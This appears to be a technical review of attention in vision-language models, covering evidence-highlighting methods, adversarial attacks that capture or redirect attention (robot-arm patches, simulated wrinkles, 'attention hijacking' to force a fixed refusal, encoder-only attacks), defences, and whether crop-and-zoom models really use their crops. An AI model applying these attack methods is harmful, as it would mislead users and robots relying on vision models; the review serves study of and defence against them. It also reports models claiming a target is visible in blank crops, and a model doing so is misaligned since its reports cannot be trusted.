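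This attention correlated with success at 0.34, or 0.41 for relative attention. When the model answered correctly, the correct option scored 0.24 and the other options 0.16. When it answered wrongly, the scores were 0.18 and 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can attend to the right place but can't reason correctly about what they see there. Their figures for wrong answers don't fit this conclusion well, because in those cases the model had not singled out the correct option. The results support it better for the quarter of puzzles in which the correct option got the most attention, where accuracy was still well below the human level. A correlation of 0.34 also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in success.

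The sample may not be typical either. The reported tests imply that about 88 of the 200 answers (44%) were correct, while no model in the main results averaged more than about 33% on the whole benchmark.

The results probably differ from those on TextVQA because the relevant region is of a different kind. The model can use a question about the name on a shop sign to find where to look before it has read anything. In a puzzle, it has to work out the answer before it can pick out the correct option, so attention to that option may be a result of solving the puzzle. The model does not seem to simply attend to whichever option it is about to choose, because wrongly chosen options received no more attention than the correct ones.

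### VEA: darkening the rest of the image

Liu and colleagues call their remedy Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA). It requires no training and works in five steps.

1. Score every layer on 100 questions with marked evidence, and keep the 10% of layers with the highest AUROC. This is necessary only once per model.
2. Run the model on the new image and question, and average each patch's attention over the chosen layers.
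3. Look for isolated peaks, which are usually artefacts. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every one of its neighbours, replace its score with their average.
4. Blur the scores into a smooth mask, so that the highlighted area has no hard edges.
5. Darken the parts of the image where the mask is low, and ask the model the question again with the edited image.

For a pixel with brightness $I$ and a mask value $\tilde e$ between 0 and 1, the new brightness is

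$$\hat I=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\big)\,I$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a pixel at the centre of the highlight can keep its full brightness, while one far outside it loses half. The paper says larger values of $\alpha$ darken the background, but in the formula they brighten it. The description and the formula agree at 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, so the mistake affects only the comparison of different settings.

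VEA raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across eight models and four datasets of questions about photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. A rival method, which has the model describe the image before answering and uses no attention map, gained about 3.6 points on average. Another, which highlights image regions using the last layer's attention, gained about 2.2.

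The quality of the mask matters, but pinpoint precision seems less important. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points without the choice of layers and by 5.1 without the blur. The blur is also wide, with a size of half the image's shorter side.

VEA changes the prompt as well as the image, telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. Most answers in these datasets are words in the picture, so the instruction might help even without the highlight. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt on its own, and it changed average accuracy by less than a point for every model, but its wording differed from VEA's. The proper control would be VEA's prompt with the original image.

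On TextVQA, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 48.4% on exact match but 27.8% on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. By the paper's definitions, F1 can't be lower than exact match, because an exact match has an F1 of 1. The exact-match test was probably more lenient than stated, perhaps accepting longer answers that contain the right words. The new prompt alone raised F1 to 44.0% while exact match stayed about the same, which suggests that a prompt can change how this model phrases its answers without making more of them right.

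### The test on damaged images

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA images that they had damaged by adding random noise, reducing the number of pixels, or blanking out randomly chosen patches. VEA improved accuracy for every type and level of damage. It added 16.4 points with 60% noise, on a scale where 100% leaves only noise, and 25.8 points with 30% of the patches blank.

The relative gains, over 110% and over 220%, are so large because accuracy was low to start with. A gain of 16.4 points can exceed 110% only if the unaided score was below 14.9% (16.4 / 1.10). For masking, the same calculation puts the unaided score below 11.7% (25.8 / 2.20).

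| LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA | Unaided | With VEA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 48.4% | 75.3% | 26.9 |
| 60% noise | at most 14.9% | at most 31.3% | 16.4 |
| 30% of patches blank | at most 11.7% | at most 37.5% | 25.8 |

The model still lost most of its accuracy. VEA also helped more on clean images than on noisy or masked ones, so the drop from clean to noisy images was 10.5 points larger with VEA than without it. However, the model kept a larger share of its clean accuracy with VEA. If the true scores are close to these upper limits, it kept about 42% under noise, compared with 31% without VEA, and 50% under masking, compared with 24%. VEA clearly made the model more accurate on damaged images, but whether it made the model more robust depends on the measure.

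This was also an unusually favourable case, because the gain of 26.9 points on undamaged images is by far the largest for any model and dataset in the study. On the same dataset, LLaVA-NeXT-13B gained 8.9 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 4.4.

The attention maps came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting LLaVA-NeXT's own attention took too much memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the stronger model, scoring 85.9% on TextVQA without any help. Borrowed maps cannot explain all of VEA's success on undamaged images, since the four Qwen and Gemma models used their own maps and gained 5.5 points on average. But the test on damaged images used only LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

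Liu and colleagues do not say whether Qwen received the damaged image or the original. If it received the damaged one, its attention was still useful despite heavy noise, which would be good evidence for robustness. If it received the original, the highlight gave LLaVA-NeXT information that the damage had removed. Repeating the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with maps computed from the damaged images, would show whether attention remains useful under heavy noise. Highlighting a random region for comparison would show how much the highlight's location mattered.

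Fewer refusals may explain another part of the gain. Both prompts instructed the model to say it could not answer if the image contained no relevant evidence. A model may well refuse when the image is mostly noise, and VEA's extra instruction to use words from the highlighted region may encourage it to guess instead. Counting the refusals under each prompt would test this.

Random noise is also an easier test than a deliberate attack. If an attacker shifted the attention map to the wrong region, VEA would highlight that region and darken the evidence.

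### Errors that remain when attention is steered

Wu and colleagues steer a model's attention without editing the image. Their method, InCue, starts with the attention $A_i$ that each image token receives from the text. It then measures how sensitive the model's uncertainty is to that token:

$$S_i\propto\left\lVert\frac{\partial H}{\partial u_i}\right\rVert,\qquad J_i\propto A_i\,S_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the token's vector and $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. The product $J_i$ is large only for tokens that the model attends to and that could change its uncertainty. InCue finds the part of the image where $J$ is strongest, gives it extra weight, and uses the result as a target. It then adjusts the image tokens over six gradient steps so that more attention falls on the target. Like an adversarial attack, InCue changes the model's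 input and keeps its weights fixed, but the change is meant to improve the answer.

The researchers also tested the method with the true evidence box as the target. With images reduced to at most 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 70.7% of the V\* questions correctly unaided, 75.4% with InCue and 77.0% with the true box. InCue corrected eleven answers and made two wrong, a net gain of nine. Even when the method steered attention towards the true box, 23% of answers were still wrong.

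Two controls make this better evidence than the VEA test. At 576 tokens, steering towards the true box raised accuracy from 61.3% to about 66%, but shuffling the target's positions removed the gain, so the location mattered. At 1,024 tokens, after InCue had adjusted the tokens, blanking out the few that covered the evidence reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 44.5%. Blanking out the same number elsewhere did not turn any correct answers wrong. This fits the original argument that attention protects the model, but only against the loss of a few background tokens.

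Wu and colleagues also raised the attention scores of the evidence tokens directly, without altering the tokens. This added 6.3 points, as much as steering towards the true box. The intervention tests the weight path more cleanly than the heatmaps from attacked models do. More attention to the evidence can correct a wrong answer, so an attack that moved attention away could presumably make a correct answer wrong.

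Steering did little to offset the loss of resolution. Going from full resolution to 576 tokens lowered the model's accuracy on V\* by 17.8 points without InCue (from 79.1% to 61.3%) and by 17.3 points with it (from 81.7% to 64.4%). Unlike the VEA test, this test used the model's own attention on the degraded image.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the input no longer contains the necessary details. When the target is extremely small, a model can concentrate its attention on it without becoming much more likely to answer correctly.

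Language priors cause other errors. In two of the examples from Wu and colleagues, the model assumed that a fire hydrant was red and a tablecloth white, even after steering. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports the same kind of error in five leading models from 2025. All five counted correctly in unaltered pictures of familiar things. In altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs, they averaged 17% accuracy on counting questions, and about three quarters of their answers were the familiar number. The experiment did not measure attention, so it is unclear whether the models attended to the altered parts of the pictures.

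In the last group, the model is confident in its wrong answer. In several examples, steering made the right answer more likely, but still less likely than the wrong one. InCue helped most when the model was undecided. At the best settings tried, InternVL3-8B gained 23.4 points on the third of V\* questions where its top two answers were closest, compared with 8.9 points on all of them. The difficulty of correcting confident mistakes could limit InCue's use as a defence, because optimised noise can make a model very confident in a wrong answer, as the attack by Xu and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues did not test InCue on adversarial images.

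## Attacks on attention in current vision-language models

Wu and colleagues steered a model's attention to improve its answers, but attackers can manipulate attention too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention manipulation as a separate class of attack, in which misleading parts of the input gain influence or relevant parts lose it. Some recent attacks move the attention map, while others leave it on the right object but cause the model to misdescribe that object. Some attacks involve only the image encoder.

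### How one token can take most of the attention

The softmax function makes attention easy to capture. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns an image into 576 tokens. Suppose a word in the question gives all of them the same score, so that each gets 1/576 of the attention to the image. If an attacker raises one token's score by $\Delta$, that token's weight becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+575}$$

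| Lead over the other tokens | Share of the attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 3.4% |
| 6.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 97% |

When one token's score leads the others by 10, the other 575 tokens share less than 3% of the attention, although their scores have not changed. Using more tokens offers little protection, because the lead needed to take half the attention grows only with the logarithm of their number. With ten times as many tokens, that lead rises from 6.4 to 8.7.

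A lead of this size can come from a modest change to the token's key. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{D_k}$. If the attacker can move each of the $D_k$ numbers in the key by $\delta$, in whichever direction helps, the score rises by

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D_k}}\sum_{k=1}^{D_k}\delta\,|q_k|=\delta\,\sqrt{D_k}\;\overline{|q|}$$

where $\overline{|q|}$ is the average size of the numbers in the query. If that average is 1 and the vectors have 128 numbers, a change of 0.57 per number is enough for a lead of 6.4. With 64 numbers it takes 0.8.

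The derivative of a token's attention weight $\alpha$ with respect to its score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.0017 when all scores are equal and 0.25 when the token has half the attention. This helps explain why gradient-based attacks tend to make little use of the attention weights.

The calculation covers one query in one attention head, but an attacker usually has to capture many. In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues used random vectors to study when a single key can capture many queries. Their simulated attacker could change only one token and had to give it at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. Among 576 equal tokens, getting 99% of the attention requires a lead of about 11. Smaller changes were enough when the vectors were longer, when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights, and when the average input was further from zero. Moving the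 average input away from zero makes the queries and keys form separate clusters, which lets one key capture many queries.

Training seems to create these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the first layer of an image classifier, this value rose from 0.8 before training to 61 or 175 afterwards, depending on the model.

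The patches that reduced some classifiers' accuracy to 0% also worked on DETR, an object-detection transformer, whose mean average precision (a standard detection score) fell below 3%. Patches trained with an added objective for the attention scores did more damage than ordinary gradient attacks, which is better evidence that attention matters than a heatmap would be. However, a token that receives more attention also adds more of its own content to the weighted sum, so these attacks work through both the attention weights and the token's content. The tests also didn't require any of these models to answer questions.

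### A patch in a robot's view

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a patch on three models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The patch could have any colours and covered 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 view, about 5% of the image. They computed it from the encoders alone, using an objective that did not include attention weights. The objective made the image vectors differ from those of the clean view and changed their similarity to the words of the instruction.

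The control was a patch of random noise of the same size. The figures below are failure rates averaged over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Tasks failed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| Optimised patch | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |
| Patch optimised on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |

The last row tests transfer, with the attacker having only the base model from which the victim was fine-tuned. The patch still worked well against OpenVLA, but on π0 the failure rate was only 4.5 points higher than with random noise. The researchers did not try a patch from one family of models on another, so "model-agnostic" in the title means that the same method works on several models, not that the same patch does. A patch computed on one set of tasks did transfer to the others, and OpenVLA again failed every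 time.

The evidence about attention consists of pictures. Xu, Koh and colleagues kept the patch in the top left corner and averaged attention across the heads in OpenVLA's first and last layers. For the few words they show, attention in the clean view fell on the robot's arm and other prominent objects. The random patch hardly changed this, but the optimised patch drew most of the attention to the corner. They did not measure how much attention the patch received over many images, or compare failed runs with successful ones.

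In their control, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 21 points although the attention maps stayed largely stable, so a patch can do harm without capturing attention. The optimised patch may have caused its additional failures by drawing attention, by corrupting the vectors of other image regions, or both.

All the patches had shapes reminiscent of a robot arm, and the researchers suspect that the image encoders had overfitted to arms, which appear in nearly every training image. The words normally attend to the arm, so another possibility is that they attended to the patch because it resembled one. In that case, the patch's content caused the shift in attention. Blocking the text's attention to the patch, as Huynh and colleagues did with distracting images, would show how many of the failures depend on that attention.

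### What fine-tuning the encoder restored

In the same study, the researchers tested a defence on OpenVLA. They fine-tuned the image encoder to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They also tested the defence against two earlier attacks designed for OpenVLA, UADA and UPA, which directly distort the robot's movements.

| Tasks completed by OpenVLA | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
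|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random patch | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Optimised patch | 0% | 34.2% |
| UADA patch | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| UPA patch | 2.6% | 38.6% |

Fine-tuning repaired almost all the damage from random noise but less than half the damage from the optimised patch. The benefit also depended on the task. With the optimised patch in view, the robot completed 61% of the tasks that tested spatial relations but only 9% of the long tasks. Without a patch, it completed about half of the long tasks.

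These results may be too favourable, because the researchers do not say whether they computed new patches against the fine-tuned encoder, as an attacker with access to it could. The researchers also show no attention maps for the defended model. Such maps would have linked the shift in attention to the failures if they had shown attention returning to the objects in the runs that succeeded and staying on the patch in those that failed.

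### Simulated wrinkles

*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated the wrinkles of a creased photograph or buckled poster by shifting pixels along folds of three sizes and adjusting the brightness to match. The attack set no limit on how much each pixel could change. The search tried up to 350 versions of each image and, among those that fooled the model, favored the ones most similar to the original. The wrinkles were probably still noticeable, since GPT-4o's average naturalness rating was 3.65 for the clean photographs and between 2.29 and 2.72 for the wrinkled ones.

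The search ran on four CLIP-type classifiers with 300 photographs and lowered their accuracy by 32 to 54 points. Hu, Sun and colleagues then gave the same wrinkled images to models that answer questions. For comparison, they used three earlier attacks that alter light or shadow, the strongest of which is included in the table.

| Answers that GPT-4 judged correct | Clean | Lighting attack | Wrinkles |
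|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 48% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 43% | 40% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 19% | 14% |
| BLIP-2 with CLIP encoder | 63% | 38% | 32% |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP encoder | 54% | 33% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP | 68% | 44% | 41% |

Accuracy fell by 23 to 31 points, 3 to 6 points more than under the lighting attack. This is only partly transfer to unseen models, because the search ran on the same type of image encoder that each language model contains, although it never used the language models themselves.

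It is also unclear how much the search contributed. The study does not define its "random" version, which caused roughly three quarters of the drop in the classifiers' accuracy. If that version used wrinkles with randomly chosen settings, most of the damage came from the wrinkling itself, and ordinary creases would be a serious problem even without a deliberate attack.

The attention maps come from the classifiers, not from the models that answered questions. In the examples shown, attention moved from the object to nearby textures or the surroundings. The researchers did not measure this shift across the whole set or test whether it caused the errors. Wrinkles also deform the object, so attention may have moved because the object had become harder to recognise.

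Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Forbid Your Attention*, measured how attention responds to altered shapes. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. The amplitude of each wave mostly determines texture and style, and its phase determines where edges and contours fall. When the researchers combined the phase of one photograph with the amplitude of another, four vision-language models followed the phase 86% to 89% of the time. The similarity of their attention was 0.80 to 0.86 when an image kept its phase and only 0.41 to 0.44 when it kept its amplitude. Attention therefore depends heavily on contours, which wrinkles bend. But this would also be true of a model with perfect attention, because an image without its contours no longer shows the same objects. The researchers then built an attack that confines its noise to the contours.

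### Making the image outweigh the question

The clearest evidence that manipulating attention can help an attack concerns how attention is divided between image and text, not among regions of the image. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who had full access to the model, wanted one altered image to produce the same fixed response, such as a polite refusal, whatever the user asked. Ordinary attacks computed for one question often failed on another. In the attention heads they examined, the response attended mainly to the image when an attack worked on a new question, and this pattern broke down when the attack failed.

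This was only a correlation, so they added a term to the objective that rewards attention to the image and penalises attention to the text. The table compares the resulting attack with the best of three attacks without this term.

| Success rate | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, best other attack | 98.8% | 96.4% | 85.6% |
| Same question, with attention term | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
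| Similar questions, best other attack | 52.0% | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| Similar questions, with attention term | 86.0% | 97.1% | 79.0% |
| Unrelated questions, best other attack | 23.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated questions, with attention term | 67.4% | 95.7% | 66.2% |

The term made almost no difference for the original question, where attacks already succeeded without it. For unrelated questions, it raised the success rate from a few percent to 66% or more on two of the models. Wang and colleagues also changed how the optimisation step size decreased, which may account for part of the gain. However, the large differences between the rows suggest that attention was the main reason.

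The 2017 attacks on question-answering models rarely produced answers that did not suit the question. Wang and colleagues seem to have weakened that protection by reducing the question's influence. Their results do not show whether moving attention from one object to another would help an attacker as much.

### A brown house that became red

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) states that a successful adversarial example should disperse the model's attention or move it off the correct region. Its heatmaps show attention spreading into the background in TCL, an older image-and-text model. However, an attack called IPGA-R succeeds without such a shift.

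*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to change a model's answer about one object without changing its other answers. The attack uses the Q-Former, a component that connects the image encoder to the language model in some designs. The Q-Former has 32 learned queries, each of which attends to parts of the image and returns one vector. The attack alters the image to move these vectors towards a false description, and a version called IPGA-R adds a penalty for changing the vectors least related to that description. No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255.

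The main test used 1,065 images, each with a target question and a question about a different region. All five open models had answered both questions correctly on the clean images. A separate test of two commercial models used 500 images.

| IPGA-R | Target question: chosen false answer | Unrelated question: still correct |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 86.0% |
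| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 65.5% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.2% | 92.6% |

The attack was less selective than its examples suggest. All the unrelated answers had been correct before the attack, and the noise made 14% to 26% of them wrong on the open models. Chain-of-Attack, the strongest earlier method, made 26% to 39% wrong. Cao and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how many unrelated answers change under any disturbance. Chance is unlikely to explain the target answers, because the models had to give one particular false answer.

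The attacker used the same pretrained image encoder as the open models, so only the attacks on commercial models tested transfer to unknown systems. Success rates were much lower on the commercial models, but still higher than Chain-of-Attack's 8.8% on GPT-4 and 5.6% on Gemini 2.5.

In the example with attention maps, the attack was meant to change a brown house to red. The similarity between the word "red" and the closest of the 32 vectors doubled, from 0.18 to 0.36, and the query behind that vector attended to the house. Another query still attended to a boy's snowsuit. The model thus attended to the right object but got its colour wrong, much as DenseCap drew correct boxes but wrote false captions.

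This is a single picture, and the query it shows may differ before and after the attack, because the researchers chose the one whose vector best matched "red" in each image. To show that attention did not move, they would have to compare each of the 32 maps before and after the attack over many images. The maps also come from the Q-Former, not from the language model that writes the answer. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT have no Q-Former, and the attack worked on them too.

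Cao and colleagues also tested four defences, each of which passes the attacked image through a filter before the model receives it.

| Chosen false answer, after filtering | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.3% | 65.5% | 52.4% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 81.9% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| JPEG compression | 22.2% | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| Learned noise removal | 15.8% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
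| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.6% |

Reconstructing the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removed most of the effect. Even JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, reduced success by about three quarters or more. On BLIP-2, however, JPEG also lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions from 85% to 65%. The researchers do not describe adapting the noise to each filter. An attacker who knew the filter could include it in the optimisation and might recover much of the lost success.

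### Attacks on the image encoder alone

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed the noise using only the image encoder, without the language model or the question. The encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. For a targeted attack, they moved the encoder's output for one photograph closer to its output for another, chosen at random. For an untargeted attack, they moved the output away from its original value. A small language model then judged whether the resulting descriptions matched.

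| Success rate | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Targeted, limit 0.20 | Untargeted, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The limits apply to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so they correspond to about 13 and 51 out of 255. Zini and colleagues call the noise imperceptible, which is doubtful for changes near the larger limit.

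Changing a model's description was much easier than making it produce a chosen one. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never produced the target description, but its own description changed in 93% of cases, so its resistance to targeted attacks would not make it reliable. The untargeted figures need a random-noise control, because the judge only had to find that two sentences described a different main idea, object or action, and noise within the same limit might sometimes cause such a difference.

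The study contains no attention maps, so it is unknown whether attention moved. It may not matter, because the language model receives all its information about the image from the encoder's output. If the noise made that output identical to the output for the target photograph, everything after it would be identical too, including the attention map. In one example, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. If the match were perfect, its attention map would be the same as for a real ambulance, and correcting the language model's attention could not recover the tank. The targeted success rates were all below 50%, which suggests that real matches are far from perfect. Xu, Koh and colleagues also computed their patch on encoders, and attention did move in their pictures.

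Zini and colleagues leave transfer and defences to future work. Transfer to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL would be simple to test, because it uses the same image encoder as the small version they attacked. Fine-tuning the encoder, a partial remedy in the robot study, would be a natural defence to try because the noise targets that component.

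## Models that crop and zoom before they answer

Zini and colleagues misled vision-language models by corrupting the image encoder's single output for a picture. Some recent models encode the image, then choose a region, crop and enlarge it, and encode the result before they answer, an approach known as "thinking with images". VEA only darkened the area around the evidence, but a crop excludes that area from the second encoding. Cropping is therefore a stricter form of localisation than soft attention, and it might offer more of the protection that people expected from attention.

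### How the loop works

The model starts with a question $Q$ and the full image $I$. At each turn it writes some reasoning, then either answers or requests a crop by giving the coordinates of a box. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep But Reliable*, write the information available to the model after $t$ crops as

$$s_t=\{(Q,I),\,(X_1,O_1),\,\dots,\,(X_t,O_t)\}$$

where $X_i$ is the model's reasoning and request at turn $i$, and $O_i$ is the crop it gets back. The full image stays in this history throughout. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, use the same loop and also let the model crop an earlier crop, with up to 100 requests per question.

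Zooming helps because a model has a limited number of tokens for each image. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow up to 10,240 tokens for the full image and 2,048 for each crop. Evidence that covers 0.3% of the image gets about 31 tokens in the full view. In a crop that covers 3% of the image, the same evidence fills a tenth of the crop and can get about 205 tokens.

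Soft attention gives some weight even to irrelevant regions, whereas a crop excludes everything outside it. The encoder processes the crop on its own, so noise elsewhere in the image cannot change the crop's features. DenseCap lacked this advantage because it computed features for the whole image before cutting out any boxes.

Noise outside the crop can still affect the answer in two ways. The model chooses the crop from the full image, so noise anywhere could lead it to the wrong region. The full image also remains in the history, so the language model can use it while processing the crop and writing the answer.

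### Whether the crop covers the evidence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared models' crops with boxes that annotators had drawn around the evidence. Their benchmark, ViEBench, has 100 perception questions and 100 reasoning questions, which also require prior knowledge and several steps of logic. The evidence covers 0.32% of the image on average for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions. For a crop $C$ and an evidence box $E$, the overlap score is

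$$\text{IoA}=\max\left(\frac{|C\cap E|}{|E|},\;\frac{|C\cap E|}{|C|}\right)$$

where $|\cdot|$ is an area. A crop counts as right if its score is above 0.5. Combining this with the correctness of the answer gives four categories.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right crop | valid grounded reasoning | ground-success answer-failure |
| Wrong crop | ungrounded correct answer | dual ground-answer failure |

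The table below gives the share of each category for four open models.

| Model and task | Right crop, right answer | Right crop, wrong answer | Wrong crop, right answer | Wrong crop, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, perception | 41% | 3% | 38% | 18% |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| PixelReasoner, perception | 54% | 12% | 24% | 11% |
| PixelReasoner, reasoning | 40% | 23% | 23% | 15% |
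| Mini-o3, perception | 65% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, perception | 71% | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

DeepEyes answered 79 perception questions correctly, but for 38 of them its crop had missed the evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B was slightly more accurate and rarely gave a right answer after a wrong crop. On reasoning questions, all four models more often cropped the right region and still answered wrongly.

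These percentages appear to cover only the questions on which a model zoomed. This matters most for Thyme, a fifth model, which has the highest shares of right answers after wrong crops (44% and 57%). Thyme zoomed on 16% of perception questions and 7% of reasoning questions, so its percentages come from just 16 and 7 cases.

The overlap rule is also lenient. A crop that covers the whole image contains all the evidence, so it gets a perfect score even though it excludes nothing. The share of useful crops may therefore be lower than the share reported in the table.

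A model that crops the wrong region can still answer correctly without guessing, because it also sees the full image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, answered 74% of the perception questions and 58% of the reasoning questions correctly without zooming. DeepEyes scored 79% and 60%. Many of its correct answers may therefore have come from the full image rather than the crop.

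### Responses to a wrong crop

ViEBench records the crops that models chose, so a difficult question could cause both a wrong crop and a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the crops themselves. They ran three open models on V\*, the set of questions about small details, and replaced the first crop each model requested with a crop centred on the target, a random crop without the target, or a plain grey or black image.

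A judge model then decided whether the next response described the target as visible. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the sampled responses. The last row of the table is for FaithTwI, a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to use its crops.

| Model | Right crop, target reported missing | Wrong crop, target reported visible | Black image, target reported visible |
|---|---|---|---|
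| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible in almost every case, so its reports didn't indicate what the crop contained. (The paper's introduction also attributes the 98.8% to PixelReasoner, but the table gives PixelReasoner 56.9%.) PixelReasoner flagged the error in many of the random crops but hardly ever when the image was black, possibly because a random crop shows other objects that conflict with the expected one, while a black image shows nothing that contradicts the full view.

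CodeV made the opposite error. Its training rewarded zooming into the target region, but the model classified the target as missing from most of the crops that contained it. Like the grounding losses of 2019, this reward trained the model to select the right region but did not ensure that it used the region's contents.

DeepEyes may have ignored its crops because it had usually reached an answer before requesting them. On 88% of the questions, its reasoning stated or implied an answer before it requested the first crop, and 95% of those answers were also its final answers. The other models stated or implied an answer that early on 8% to 22% of questions, so PixelReasoner's and CodeV's errors probably have other causes.

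Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model as it trained. Its accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported seeing the target in wrong crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. The training rewarded right answers, so as the model needed the crop on fewer questions, the reward did less to reinforce using it.

FaithTwI was trained on questions that the model answered more accurately when it also received the right crop. It distinguished right crops from wrong ones with 94.5% accuracy, but the selection of questions seems to explain little of this. Accuracy was still 91.9% without the selection and without a related reward for answering directly when zooming was unnecessary. It was only 51.9% without an initial round of training on about 1,000 worked examples. Some of those examples showed how to recover when the first crop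 misses the target, which is close to the behaviour that the test measures.

The researchers also measured what share of its attention each model gave the first crop while writing its next response. DeepEyes gave it 0.7%, CodeV 1.1%, PixelReasoner 6.0% and FaithTwI 7.7%. The researchers suggest that FaithTwI's larger share reflects greater reliance on the crop. But PixelReasoner, whose share was nearly as large, still described the target as visible in almost every black image.

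This test covers only the first response after the crop. A model may describe a black image wrongly and still answer the question correctly from the full view, or it may detect a wrong crop but never produce the right one.

### Whether the final answer needs the crop

Chen and colleagues measured how replacing the crops affects the final answer. They wrote 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets, bookshelves and maps. In 99% of them, the target covers at most 1% of the image. They replaced every crop a model requested, not just the first, and ran two of the models with several kinds of replacement.

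| Accuracy on VisualNeedle | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the image | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Full image, no zooming | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Real crops | 56.0% | 31.2% |
| Black images | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Blurred crops | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Crops turned into a coarse mosaic | 17.3% | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Random regions without the target | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Real crops more than tripled Gemini's accuracy, and replacing them with black images removed the whole gain. Blurring the crops or applying a mosaic removed nearly all of it, even though the crops kept their general appearance, so the models needed the fine detail. Random regions helped a little, but only when they could include the target. So the benefit came from seeing the target up close, not from extra turns or extra views of the scene.

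Bad crops may also reduce accuracy. With black images, eight of the nine models were less accurate than with no zooming, and the average drop across all nine was about three points. For most individual models, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy was already low without zooming.

The harm is clearer on HR-Bench, an older set of questions about high-resolution images. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% when it received the full image and black images in place of crops, compared with 47.5% when it received only the question. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B also did worse with black crops than with no image. All three scored at least 84% with real crops. The models may have relied on the black images, or they may have kept zooming without ever answering, which counted as an error. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, scored 84% with black images and 86% with real crops.

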